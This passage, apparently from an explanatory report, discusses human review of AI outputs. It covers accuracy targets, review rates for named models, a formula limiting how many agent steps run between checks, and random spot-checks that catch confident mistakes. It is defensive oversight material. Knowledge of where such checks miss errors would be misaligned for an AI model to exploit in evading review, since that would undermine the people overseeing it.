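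The amount of review needed rises steeply with the accuracy target. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases. This is partly because the researchers required each threshold to beat the target by five points on the first half of the cases. An 85% target therefore meant reaching 90%, the same accuracy they assumed for reviewed cases.

No clinician took part, so the 90% figure is an assumption. If half of the reviewed answers were wrong, and clinicians corrected 40% of those without making any right answers wrong, reviewed cases would be right 70% of the time. Sonnet's policy would still meet the 76% target, because it requires at least 68% of reviewed cases to be right. GPT-5.4's policy requires about 81%, so it would miss the target.

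Agents can also stop for review at regular intervals. Li and colleagues suppose that each step is right with probability at least p if all the earlier ones were. To keep the chance of a faultless stretch above a target τ, a system can run at most

ln τ / ln p

steps between checks, rounded down. With p = 0.95, a target of 50% allows 13 steps and a target of 80% allows four. The formula sets a maximum, and a check should still come before any irreversible action, however recent the last one was.

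How well these checks work depends on the person making them. For a task of 100 steps with a check every 13, Li and colleagues calculate a risk of at most 3.8% that a mistake gets past at least one of the eight checks, if each check corrects 99% of faulty stretches. If each corrects only 40%, the same formula gives an upper limit of 94%.

Confident mistakes never reach a person under either confidence thresholds or screening models. The officer could spend ten minutes of the hour checking one leaf chosen at random. This will rarely find a mistake in any single report, but over many reports the council can estimate how often its agents are wrong without flagging it.
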